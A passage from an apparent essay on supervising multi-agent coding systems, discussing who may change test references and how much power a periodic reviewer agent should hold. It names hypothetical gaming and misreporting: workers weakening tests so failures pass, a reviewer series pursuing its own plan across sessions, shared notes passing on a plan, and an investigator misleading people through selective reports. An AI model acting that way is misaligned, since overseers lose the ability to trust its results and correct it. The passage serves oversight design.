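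Someone therefore needs the authority to change the reference. If the workers have that authority, they can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, and the reference is no longer fixed. In the Bun port, no tests were skipped or deleted. A sensible division is to let workers propose a new reference and let a person who does not gain from an easier test decide whether to adopt it.

### How much a reviewer may decide

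A periodic reviewer can correct some of these faults by reading widely, choosing new measurements and questioning old references. But if the reviewer can also order changes in any module and inherits its predecessors' notes and goal, the series of reviews is in effect a persistent agent. Each review may be a short session by a new instance of a model, but the series retains a memory of the past, pursues a goal over many sessions and acts on it.

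The notes matter as much as the goal because, in Cursor's system, an entry that one agent writes in the field guide can reach every later agent. The Decoder's report mentions no misuse of the guide, which has a fixed line limit, but even a short text can pass on a plan.

A slow layer needs very little freedom. It can work with a few aggregate variables, act rarely and stay under human supervision. In the 200-session project, a reviewer that chose every 20 sessions whether to order a cleanup would make ten yes-or-no decisions, with only 1,024 possible sequences. A manager could check all ten decisions against the benchmark times in a few minutes. A reviewer that writes free-form instructions has far more room to pursue a plan of its own.

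This answer is convincing for slow effects that people already understand, such as the drift of grid time, but weaker for effects nobody has foreseen. Narrowing the reviewer's view makes it safer but also makes it miss more. A reviewer limited to benchmark times would not have found the provisional block size in Bun, or the hidden hints in Farquhar and colleagues' loan applications.

One compromise is to give different reviewers different powers. An investigator could read everything but only report to people, while the reviewer that can order changes would see only a few numbers and follow a fixed rule. The investigator could still mislead people by choosing what to report. Using several investigators with different information would make this harder, and Cursor's tests suggest that they would also find more problems. In those tests, one reviewer saw a worker's full transcript, another saw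 only the result and a third saw only the code, and no single reviewer caught everything.

People can also supervise this layer more easily than the fast ones, because they can read a report every 20 sessions but can't approve each of a thousand code changes a second. They have enough time only while the slow effect stays slow, which it did not on the western grid in 1996.
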